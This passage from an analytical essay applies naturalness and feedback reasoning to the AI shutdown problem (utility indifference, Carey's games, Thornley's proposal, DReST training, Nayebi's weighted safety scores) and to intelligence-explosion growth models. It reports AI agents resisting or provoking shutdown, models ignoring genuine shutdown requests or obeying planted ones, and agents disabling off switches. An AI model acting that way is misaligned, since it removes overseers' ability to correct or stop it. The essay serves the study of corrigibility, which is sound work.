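| Balance | What follows a push? | How fast? | Over what range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House with a thermostat | The heating changes until the house is back at its target | Minutes to hours | Until the heating reaches full power |
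| The Earth's energy budget | The planet warms and emits more | Years to centuries | Wide, though a hot enough planet can no longer emit more |
| City that hires police until deaths fall | The city hires more police | After the next count of deaths | Until the budget runs out |
| City that hired police once | Nothing | | |
| A hundred fluxes | Nothing | | |

A record of steady margins cannot replace the test, because a lucky balance also looks steady until something disturbs it. If the second term does respond to the push, the margin will barely move, and a reviewer who watches only the margin may conclude that the push had no effect. The reviewer should therefore measure the second term as well. Kennaway makes a similar point about some control systems, in which an experimenter who changes one variable and sees no change in another should suspect that the two are causally connected. Sometimes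 a deliberate push is unnecessary because the system already varies enough. In Shalizi's example, small random errors in setting the heating act as pushes, and given enough data, an ordinary statistical analysis can use them to recover the equal and opposite effects of the weather and the heating.

Whether an effect seems to cancel can also depend on when it is measured. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, study quantities that react briefly to a lasting change and then return to their old value. One of their examples is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. If someone widens the drain, water leaves faster at first. The level then falls, which slows the outflow until it equals the inflow from the tap again. Seeing both the effect and the recovery requires measuring the outflow early and late, because a late measurement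 alone would suggest that the size of the drain makes no difference.

A slow response can be almost as bad as none. The larger company from the last section can do 100,000 checks a day and gets 95,000 flags. If flags rise by 8 per cent, to 102,600, the staff fall behind by 2,600 a day. If the managers notice at once but need 60 working days to hire and train more reviewers, 156,000 flags will be waiting by the time the new staff are ready. Reacting more strongly doesn't make up for the delay. Kennaway notes that when his controller's output takes effect after a delay, the controller is stable only if k is below about one divided by that delay. Managers who react strongly to old figures may hire too many people, then dismiss too many.

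Range is the easiest part to overlook, because a regulated quantity barely changes until the regulator reaches its limit. Suppose a house loses 0.4 kilowatts for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and its furnace can supply 10 kilowatts. The furnace can hold the house at 20 °C until the temperature outside reaches −5 °C. At −4 °C the house is still at 20 °C, but the furnace is running at 96 per cent of full power. The furnace's output therefore shows how close it is to its limit. In Kennaway's simulation, the output followed the disturbance almost perfectly. A company could similarly track how much of their day reviewers spend on checks.

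A feedback's target also matters. Kennaway's controller reduced the disturbance to about one twenty-third of its size. If flags typically vary by 5,000 a day and staffing could offset this equally well, the margin would typically vary by only about 220. With a target of 5,000 spare checks, the margin would almost never be negative. But if managers dismiss reviewers whenever some are idle, the same feedback holds the margin near zero, and it is negative about half the time.

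### How far feedback resembles a symmetry

In technical naturalness, a symmetry acts much like a thermostat. The electron passes the push test on paper because chiral symmetry keeps its mass small whatever a physicist changes in the theory at very short distances. In both cases, a small value stays small without precise settings, which is no longer surprising to someone who understands the mechanism.

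Unlike a symmetry, which leaves no error to correct, feedback starts to work only after something has gone wrong. Kennaway's controller changes its output only while the controlled quantity is off target, and the city hires more police only after more people have died. Feedback therefore protects poorly against failures that can't be undone.

Feedback also needs a continuing supply of resources. Kennaway counts something as a control system only if it uses a source of energy to hold a variable at its target, which excludes a nail that holds something in place. A furnace can run out of fuel, and a company can cut its review budget. An attacker can also interfere with the sensor, or push faster than the controller can respond. Cancellation due to an exact symmetry of the laws of physics doesn't have these weaknesses, because it needs no fuel, sensor or controller.

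Physicists and engineers also have different evidence. Physicists can derive from their equations what a symmetry implies for every value of a parameter, but they cannot change the constants of nature to check. Engineers can disturb a real system and observe the result, though the size and kinds of disturbance they can try are limited, and the results are weak evidence of how the system would respond outside that range.

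Some design rules come closer to a symmetry than feedback does. For example, a rule might require a person to approve each flagged action before an AI agent can carry it out. The agent then can't carry out more flagged actions than the person approves, however many are flagged, and the rule doesn't need something to go wrong first, as feedback does. But it doesn't cover harmful actions that the monitor fails to flag, and a software update could remove it.

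## Can an AI be made safe by balancing its incentives exactly?

An AI agent might also remove a safety rule itself if the rule interferes with its task. Researchers have studied this mostly through the off switch. An agent that can achieve more while it is running has a reason to stop people from switching it off. But if its designers offer it a large enough reward for shutting down, it has a reason to make people switch it off, perhaps by misbehaving. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that does useful work without trying to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

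One of the oldest proposals is to make the two outcomes worth exactly the same to the agent. The agent's safety would then depend on two large terms cancelling, as in the Higgs calculation. This requirement is stricter than Company B's, because the proposal fails if either term is larger than the other.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent the press, and should not try to cause it. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should pursue its ordinary goal.

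Current models usually stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of half-finished computing tasks and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest rate for any one model was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2.

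Without the check, models that avoided one failure tended to commit the other. On Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4 per cent of genuine requests, but it also obeyed 26 of 32 unauthorised ones planted in files. Qwen obeyed none of the planted requests but failed to comply with 47.5 per cent of the genuine ones. These tests measure whether a model stops when asked, while the theoretical work is about more capable agents, which could plan ahead to influence whether they are asked to stop.

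### A reward that compensates for shutdown

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI would take control of the detonator, or of the person, before defecting. It would have no reason to do this if it valued being blown up as much as defecting successfully.

Nobody could simply set the two values equal, because that would require knowing what defection is worth to the AI. Armstrong instead modifies the AI's utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. The AI acts to make the expected value of this number as high as possible. The modification has four steps:

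1. Choose a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, and wire the explosives so that they go off if X = 1 and almost certainly don't if X = 0.
2. Group together all possible worlds that have the same history up to X. Call such a group E, and split it into E₁, where X = 1, and E₀, where X = 0.
3. Work out the average utility in each part, U(E₁) and U(E₀).
4. Leave the utility u unchanged in E₀. In E₁, replace it with

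v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Suppose the AI expects a utility of 100 if it survives and 10 if it is destroyed. The formula adds 90 to the AI's utility in every world where the explosives go off, so its expected utility is 100 either way. The AI then gains nothing by changing the probability of an explosion.

A rule sets the compensation, so the amount can change. If the AI finds a way to achieve twice as much, so that survival is worth 200, the compensation rises from 90 to 190. The rule therefore protects the cancellation, much as chiral symmetry protects the electron's mass. Adding any amount to the value of every world with an explosion changes nothing, because the formula subtracts it again. Armstrong warns that the rule can still break if the AI learns in advance how X will turn out, because the formula may then require dividing zero by zero. He also warns that an AI that rewrites itself may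 keep the rule but undermine its purpose, for example by placing more value on defecting in worlds where X never happens.

### How exact a fixed reward must be

A designer who cannot compute this compensation might offer a fixed reward for shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is too low, the agent will accept some loss to prevent the button press, and if it is too high, it will accept some loss to cause one.

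Their formulas also show how much error is acceptable. Suppose continuing to run is worth 100 to the agent, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. By giving up a little of what it would achieve while running, the agent can lower this chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. Neither is worthwhile if the reward lies within a certain range:

| What influencing the button costs the agent | Safe range for the shutdown reward | Width of the range |
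|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.75 to 100.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 99.775 to 100.025 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 99.9775 to 100.0025 | 0.025 |

The range of rewards that would work shrinks in proportion to the effort needed to influence people. A more capable agent could presumably influence them with less effort, so its designers would have to set the reward more exactly. The right reward also changes over time. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might start out indifferent to shutdown and then win the lottery, which would give it much more to lose.

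### What the compensation hides

Soares and colleagues therefore examined a version of Armstrong's rule in a simple model where an agent acts once, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. The agent receives its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it receives a utility for shutting down properly, plus a correction that makes the two cases equal on average. This agent shuts down when told to and will not give up even a tiny amount of utility to change the chance of a press, but it fails in two other ways.

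The first involves the machines or agents it builds. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and software that obeys shutdown commands takes slightly more effort:

| | Machinery obeys shutdown | Machinery ignores shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses the button | 99.9 | 100 |
| Value if someone does, before the correction | 50 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 49.9 | 1,100 |
| Value if someone does, after the correction | 99.9 | 100 |

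The agent chooses the dangerous machinery because the correction compensates it for all the damage. The same correction that makes the agent indifferent to shutdown also makes it indifferent to how well the shutdown goes.

The second failure is that the correction can hide bad luck from the agent's calculation. An agent will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But it could build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the average value of the unpressed cases is 10. The correction raises the pressed cases to match, and building the arm appears to be worth 10. Such an agent could take wild gambles and arrange to be switched off whenever they failed.

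*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes utility indifference as a "finely tuned, compensatory reward". It also reviews causal indifference, a later variant that calculates utility as if someone had set the instruction from outside. Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building agents that resist it, but no reason to keep people properly informed.

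Soares and colleagues object to balancing in general. They write that an engineer whose toaster burns bread should not add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build an agent with no incentive to resist.

### Carey's games

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies small games between a person and an AI that tries to learn what the person values. In 10 per cent of cases, a programming error has given the AI a reward function with the wrong sign. In half of those cases, or 5 per cent overall, the error leads to an outcome worth −50 to the person, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so even if the other 95 per cent of cases went perfectly, the expected value would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

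Carey then adds an off switch and varies the AI's incentives:

| Design | Best expected value for the person |
|---|---|
| The AI decides whether to obey a shutdown instruction | Negative |
| The AI's code forces it to obey | 0.9 |
| Its code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the state in which the switch works | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |
| The same, with a compensating reward, and avoiding the switch has a trivial cost | 0.9 |
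| The same, with a compensating reward, and avoiding the switch brings a trivial gain | Negative |

With the large reward, the AI shuts down even when it is working properly, so it produces nothing. In the last two games, the compensation equals what the AI would expect to receive if it reached the switch and carried on. The AI then accepts the switch if going round it is even slightly worse, and avoids the switch if going round it is even slightly better. Carey thinks the second case is just as realistic, since the AI might find another use for the switch's parts or computing power, and calls the design "brittle".

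The designers could try to fix this by recalculating the compensation so that the AI stays exactly indifferent at every moment, but then its utility function often would not determine what it does. They could tell it to obey the person whenever its options tie, but its options would tie whenever it could influence shutdown, so the person would have to make all those decisions. These games show that the sign of a trivial effect can decide the outcome, but because Carey chose the numbers, they don't show how often this would happen in practice.

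### Why almost any improvement breaks the tie

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result from six assumptions, which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Most are standard in decision theory, such as that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices. The most controversial is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers what it expects after a press will reliably try to cause one.

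The theorem allows one exception: the agent may have no preference between being shut down and continuing to run. Whether this is feasible depends on whether the agent's preferences are complete. If they are, the agent can be indifferent only when it values the two options exactly equally, so a slight improvement to either one creates a preference. For example, if the agent learns to do its job a little faster, continuing to run becomes more valuable and it has a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley calls the target "a knife edge", meaning a condition that holds only at one exact value.

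Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it supports fears of catastrophe, because it describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that is asked to shut down learns that people expect harm if it continues, which may change what it prefers. An agent that cares about human wishes may also object to defying a request, whatever the consequences. To predict catastrophe from the theorem, one must also assume that the agent cares so little about people that it would carry on after an emphatic warning, and Thorstad thinks this assumption needs its own defence. His dog sometimes disobeys him but would never eat him, and an agent can likewise fall well short of perfect alignment without being so indifferent to people.

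If Thorstad is right about a particular agent, its incentives don't need to balance exactly, because its reasons to obey far outweigh its reasons to carry on. Biyani and colleagues found low rates of refusal, which fits this view, although in one set of tests 61 per cent of the refusals came after the model had confirmed the request was genuine. The argument is weakest when the AI is faulty, which is when an off switch matters most. In Carey's games, the faulty AI takes the harmful action whatever it learns about the person's wishes, because its error turns the harm into a reward.

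### Preferences that ignore the length of a life

Thornley's own solution is to give up complete preferences. Someone who cannot decide between becoming a nurse and becoming a teacher will probably still be undecided if the nursing job pays 10 euros a year more. Neither job is better, but they are not exactly equal either, so a small improvement to one does not decide the choice.

In Thornley's proposal, an agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until it shuts down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose at random. Thornley's agent always chooses the best available trajectory of a given length, but chooses at random between lengths.

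In the real world, agents can rarely choose a length directly and can only change the probabilities. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, the agent will then choose option X over option Y if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the trajectory has length l, and each sum covers every possible length. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear, so the agent acts as if it cannot affect when it shuts down.

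Suppose an agent writes reports, and its operators will switch it off either at noon or in the evening. Resisting would take as long as writing one report, and would cut the chance of a noon shutdown from 90 to 10 per cent.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Reports if it stops at noon | 10 | 9 |
| Reports if it stops in the evening | 20 | 19 |
| Expected reports, which an ordinary agent maximises | 11 | 18 |
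| Sum over both lengths, which Thornley's agent maximises | 30 | 28 |

The ordinary agent resists, but Thornley's agent does not. If they could write 2,000 reports by evening instead of 20, the ordinary agent would have far more reason to resist, but the two sums for Thornley's agent would be 2,010 and 2,008, which still differ by 2. Adding the same amount to the value of every trajectory of one length never changes the choice Thornley's agent makes, so nobody has to balance the value of a long trajectory against that of a short one.

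However, Carey's trivial gain is still a problem. If the agent could dismantle the off switch and use the parts to write an extra tenth of a report by noon, its sums would be 30.2 for doing so and 30 for leaving the switch alone, so it would dismantle it. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always uses resources, and that an agent like this would disable a switch only as a by-product of its work. He suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. Whether a small effect is positive or negative can therefore still matter, but the agent has no reason to look for ways round the switch.

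Thorstad's second objection is that this safety reduces the agent's performance. In a simple game, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before it shuts down, or press a button that delays shutdown and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent always presses the button. Thornley's agent presses it half the time and collects 3 on average. If the later coin were worth 1,000, the ordinary agent would collect 1,000 and Thornley's agent an average of 501, so the loss can grow without limit. The indifference to running longer that makes the agent safe also causes this loss, because it persists even when people would want the extra work. Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem, but cite Thornley's argument that such agents could still be useful in less predictable settings. In their April 2026 paper, they left testing that to future work.

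### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley and his collaborators train such agents with a reward called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tried it on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid, which also contains a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

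λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of this length. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in eight of ten rounds. In the next round, the first factor is 0.73 for the long trajectory and 1.37 for the short one. Since the agent can't remember which length it has overused, its best policy is to choose at random.

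Dividing by m makes the best long trajectory worth as much as the best short one, so the reward does contain a balance, but it does not have to be exact. With λ = 0.9 and 32 rounds, the settings that Cullen and colleagues used for their grid agents, the best policy chooses each length half the time if m is correct. If an error in m makes coins on the long trajectory count double, the best policy chooses that trajectory about 54 per cent of the time. If they count ten times too much, the figure is still only about 61 per cent, because the penalty for repetition limits the effect of the error. Utility indifference would fail if its shutdown reward were wrong by a factor of ten.

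Trained agents don't fully match the best policy. Cullen and colleagues trained agents on one set of grids, tested them on new ones, and scored their randomness from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for choosing each equally often. The agents scored 0.75 to 0.77, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0 and collected a smaller share of the coins available for the length they chose. In 1,000 written versions of the task, a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, chose the long option 436 times and the short one 564 times.

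Whether this makes an agent safe to switch off is a separate question. The paper tested the language model on 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to avoid shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports newer results for two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred.

| Model and behaviour | Without DReST | With DReST |
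|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B: how often it influenced the overseer | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B: average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the same | 42% | 23% |

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports in its newer results that Qwen's most likely choice was to influence shutdown on 59 per cent of prompts before this training and on 1 per cent afterwards. For Llama, the figure fell from 53 per cent to zero. These are large improvements, but the theory requires an agent that never gives anything up to influence shutdown. The smallest model's rate of 47 per cent is close to a coin toss, so it may have learned to choose at random in general, including when it should reliably allow shutdown.

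### Ranking safety above the task

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi, at Carnegie Mellon University, replaces the balance with a ranking. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi 2026), an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. It receives five separate scores: for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order and

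- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

B is the largest possible task score, and c is the size of the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect. If B = 1 and c = 0.5, weights of 20, 10, 6, 5 and 1 meet all three conditions. The task score has a limit, so no success at the task can make up for acting without approval.

The conditions are inequalities, so a designer doesn't have to hit an exact value. Doubling the first weight to 40 does no harm. Like Company A, the design has a wide margin.

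The scores themselves can be wrong, however, since an agent would have to learn them. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the probability of a safety failure is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × error in the weighted sum)

where each Δ measures how comfortably the weights meet one of the conditions. Larger safety weights increase the Δs, but they also magnify any errors in the safety scores. Suppose a designer multiplies the four safety weights in the example by some large number, and each score, on a scale from −1 to 1, can be wrong by 0.01. If the errors all add up, the limit on the probability of failure never falls below about 96 per cent, however large the weights. Reducing it to 1 per cent would take scores accurate to about 0.0001. This is a worst-case limit, and the true probability could be much lower, but it shows that precise scores have taken the place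 of a precise balance.

The guarantee is much weaker for tasks with many steps. The theorem requires every Δ to exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor, which is the value the agent places on a reward one step ahead relative to the same reward now. The weights can satisfy this only if the discount factor is below about a tenth, which would make the agent very short-sighted. Even then, the upper limit on the probability of failure grows more than a billionfold over ten steps. Nayebi trains no agents in the paper and says the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

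An agent with this design also waits for approval before every action whenever it can. Carey had rejected a similar tie-breaking rule because it defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. An older objection from Soares and colleagues applies to the truthfulness score. They argue that a penalty for deception gives an agent with the wrong goals a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the penalty does not cover. Giving the score a large weight would not help with lies it does not detect.

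### From exact values to reliable learning

Both replacements remove the need to set one incentive exactly equal to another, but neither guarantees that an agent will learn what its designers intended. Errors in learning are also harder to measure than an error in a reward. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that making an agent reliably neutral about shutdown may be as hard as making it share human preferences. Thornley hypothesizes that neutrality is easier, because trainers can easily observe a trajectory's length and the rule is simple enough to carry over to new situations.

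Trainers could test this by changing one of the large terms, as with the thermostat and the Earth's energy budget. They could make running longer worth ten times as much to the agent, then a thousand times, and check whether it becomes more willing to accept a loss to avoid shutdown. An agent that had learned Thornley's preferences would not change its behaviour, but one that had only learned to treat similar rewards as equal would start to resist shutdown. When Cullen and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B's choice between lengths, the larger coin was always worth less than twice as much as the smaller one.

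## Does steady AI progress depend on an exact balance?

Running tests like these and acting on their results takes time. Many safety plans therefore assume that AI will improve gradually, so that developers can study each model before building a much stronger one, and governments can correct mistakes while they are still small. Past progress supports this assumption, but people did nearly all of the research behind that progress. AI systems now do a growing share, and each improvement may speed up the next. If this feedback became strong enough to keep accelerating progress, it would lead to what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

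### The soft takeoff keyhole

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, argued that gradual self-improvement would take an unlikely coincidence. He compared it to owning a bond that pays the same sum every year. The owner's wealth grows linearly if the payments are saved, but it compounds if they are spent on more bonds. An AI that improves its own design is also reinvesting its gains. Yudkowsky expected that improvements would either stop leading to further improvements, so that progress soon died out, or multiply until the AI would "go FOOM", his term for an explosive rise in ability. A gradual course would have to pass through what he called the "soft takeoff keyhole". He doubted this would happen because it would need an "exactly right law of diminishing returns", a phrase quoted on the wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*.

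Yudkowsky's argument against expecting steady AI progress is a naturalness argument. As an AI improves, it gets better at research, but the remaining research gets harder. Progress stays steady only if the two effects match, and Yudkowsky saw nothing that would keep them matched. He considered such a match improbable, as 't Hooft did for cancelling parameters, and both judgments need a prior to say how probable a match is.

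One commenter, Phil, raised this difficulty at the time. Yudkowsky had said that nobody could predict the course of a takeoff mathematically, because real progress would be full of jumps and bottlenecks, so Phil asked how he could call any particular law of diminishing returns unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of the keyhole that the asteroid Apophis must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing its exact path. But astronomers have tracked Apophis and know roughly how its possible paths are spread. Yudkowsky had no comparable measurements of how research gets harder for an AI.

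His second keyhole concerns speed. Only a narrow band of the speeds at which an AI might improve would look gradual to people, just as only a narrow band of the universe's temperatures suits life. Phil answered that people would do the early research and supply the parts, so the AI's pace would be tied to theirs for the first year or decade. If so, a match between the two speeds would have an ordinary cause.

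Another commenter called "flatline or FOOM" a false dichotomy, because m can take any value in the equation for compound growth, dy/dt = my, and growth is smooth for all of them. That is correct, but the equation assumes that the rate of improvement is exactly proportional to y, which is the coincidence Yudkowsky doubted. The wiki page's compiler was puzzled that other researchers who modelled the problem mathematically usually got a gradual takeoff. Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on who does the research.

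### Who does the research

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress:

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × R^l

apart from a constant. Here A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and R is research effort. The number b measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The number l measures how much a larger effort helps: at l = 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and at lower values the extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Dividing both sides by A gives

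growth rate of A = R^l / A^b

Both R^l and A^b can become enormous, and growth is steady only while they stay in proportion. The outcome depends largely on the ratio of the exponents, r = l/b, which is called the returns to research. If r is 1.2 and research effort keeps growing, each doubling of cumulative effort eventually brings 1.2 doublings of efficiency.

Suppose first that people do all the research and their effort grows at a steady rate g. Progress slows if efficiency gets ahead, because A^b outgrows R^l, and speeds up if efficiency falls behind. The growth rate of efficiency therefore settles at l × g/b, or rg, for any positive b. When effort doubles every two years, efficiency ends up doubling every 20 months if r is 1.2 and every 30 months if r is 0.8. A 10 per cent change in r changes the pace by 10 per cent, a sensitivity of 1. Steady progress needs no tuning here because feedback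 restores the balance, much as it does for the Earth's energy budget.

Yudkowsky would not have objected, because he thought steady progress was far more likely when the intelligence making the improvements stays roughly constant, as when human brains improve technology. His argument was about what happens when the AI does the research.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(b(r − 1)), which is constant only if r is exactly 1. Progress speeds up without limit if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that economists call steady growth in such models a knife edge.

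People and AI will probably share the work for some time before that. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency increases research effort by s per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in human effort increases it by 1 − s per cent. As long as rs is below 1, growth still settles, at a rate of

r(1 − s)g / (1 − rs)

With r = 1.2, the settled rate is 1.2g when people do all the work (s = 0), 1.5g at s = 0.5 and 6g at s = 0.8. Above s = 0.83 there is no settled rate. So progress can stay steady without tuning for most of the way to full automation and then stop being steady. A long steady record is therefore poor evidence about what comes next.

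### How slowly a near miss appears

A pencil standing slightly off balance falls within seconds, but AI progress would take much longer to depart from steady growth if r were slightly above 1. The table assumes that AI does all the research, that b = 1, and that software efficiency is initially tripling every year.

| r | Growth rate after a thousandfold gain, compared with the start | Years to a thousandfold gain |
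|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 56 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 1.05 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 1.8 |

At r = 1.05, growth is technically explosive, and in the model A becomes infinite after about 18 years. But for the first five years, someone measuring the pace might not be able to tell it from steady growth. If anything, these figures exaggerate the acceleration, because economists usually assume that l is no more than 1. In that case, r = 1.2 requires b to be 0.83 or less, and a thousandfold gain multiplies the growth rate by at most about 3.2.

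If "steady" means that the growth rate changes by less than a factor of two during a thousandfold gain, r can be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.1. For that gain, the sensitivity of the final growth rate to r is about 7 near r = 1, or a tuning of roughly 14 per cent on Giudice's convention. Even the theorists who insisted on tuning no worse than 10 per cent before LEP2 would have accepted that. The sensitivity increases only with the logarithm of the gain, reaching 28 for a trillionfold gain.

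A safety plan does not need r to be close to 1. If r is 0.5, progress fades and the testers have more time than they planned for. The plan is at risk only if r is too high, so it needs r to be safely below the values at which progress outruns the tests.

Even r = 1 may not be enough, because steady progress can be fast. If automating research multiplied the pace by ten at the start, the thousandfold gain in the table's third row would take seven and a half months instead of six years. A regulator who needs a year to respond would be too late, even though the growth rate stayed constant.

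### Between steady and explosive

The knife edge also depends on the assumption that dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, which economists use because it is convenient. Under that assumption, every power above 1 makes A infinite in a finite time. Ord points out that other formulas give intermediate results. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, A eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite. Starting from 10, it reaches about 500 after one unit of time, 20 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

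If only powers are considered, such a curve would need an even finer coincidence than steady growth. But Ord replies that "the assumption of the functional form is then doing most of the work", and that anyone who gives formulas like A log A some probability will find the zone between steady growth and infinity less improbable. This is the problem of priors again, applied to whole curves. Ord's reply makes these intermediate curves more plausible, but it gives little reason to expect gradual progress.

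What Ord calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, is more relevant to safety. Suppose each AI designs a successor that is twice as efficient. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. But real generations need experiments and training runs. If no generation can take less than a month, growth soon settles at one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year. This limit ends the explosive period and makes progress steady without an exact balance, though at a pace that no testing programme could match.

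*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Its model uses the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder. The effects of each improvement weaken from cycle to cycle if the ratio is below 1, but if it is above 1 they build up until the length of the development cycle limits them or rising difficulty ends the acceleration. In the model, if several organisations share improvements, the industry as a whole can be above this threshold even when each organisation on its own is below it. A company that measured only its own feedback could therefore wrongly conclude that steady progress was assured.

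Someone could also keep the pace steady on purpose. Yudkowsky compared a self-improving AI to a pile of uranium, in which adding more material can tip the chain reaction from dying out to running away. Yet nuclear reactor operators hold the reaction at the exact balance for months by moving control rods and relying on a design that damps small changes. Ord's list of possible restrictions on AI includes a limit on how much capabilities may increase each month and compulsory pauses at set levels. An enforced limit would be a protecting mechanism, so steady progress under it would not be a coincidence, though the progress would stay steady only as long as the limit was enforced.

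### Estimates of r

While people did the research, r was in principle easy to estimate, because software efficiency should grow r times as fast as research effort. The research organisation Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, compared the two growth rates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, using the number of human researchers to represent effort. It found that efficiency was probably growing faster than effort, which would put r above 1.

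Other estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision, with wide uncertainties. A 2025 Forethought analysis by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a median of 1.2.

That range gives Yudkowsky's argument the prior it lacked. If equal ratios within it are equally likely, and b is 1, a thousandfold gain would turn out as follows:

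| Course of progress | Range of r | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate falls by more than half | Below 0.9 | 37% |
| Growth rate stays within a factor of two | 0.9 to 1.1 | 9% |
| Growth rate more than doubles | Above 1.1 | 54% |

On these figures, progress has about one chance in eleven of passing through Yudkowsky's keyhole. The keyhole is narrow, as he said, but those odds are far better than the ones that worry physicists. A safety plan that only needs progress not to accelerate out of control would also work in the first row's case, which raises its chance to 46 per cent. That is still too low to rely on, but only because r may well be too high.

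The estimates share a weakness, because the ratio of the two growth rates equals r only after growth has settled. Suppose that r and l are really 1, effort grows by 65 per cent a year, and efficiency starts out growing at twice its settled rate. Two years later, efficiency would still be growing about 22 per cent faster than its settled rate, and a researcher who divided its growth rate by that of effort would estimate r at 1.2. This small error would make steady growth look like an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research when growth has not settled as future work.

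Progress also depends on more than efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which lets AI do more of the work it can already do, from capability, which the paper defines as the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Since r describes only the feedback from efficiency, Ord regards models based on r as something of a lower bound on how fast progress could be.

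### Whether research needs more computers

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and companies have been buying it quickly. An estimate of r that leaves it out can be too high. For example, if in one year software efficiency triples, the number of researchers grows 2.5-fold and the computing power for experiments grows fourfold, then r is 1.2 when researchers are the only input. If both inputs count equally, research effort has grown faster, so r is only 0.95.

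The threshold for acceleration also rises when AI takes over the research on a fixed stock of computers. Only the labour half of the effort then grows with A, so r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. With the same figures, the feedback falls from 20 per cent above the threshold to less than half of it.

Counting both inputs equally in this way is still a guess about how well one can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The next table shows how much total effort rises when labour multiplies and computing power stays fixed, if the two start out equally important.

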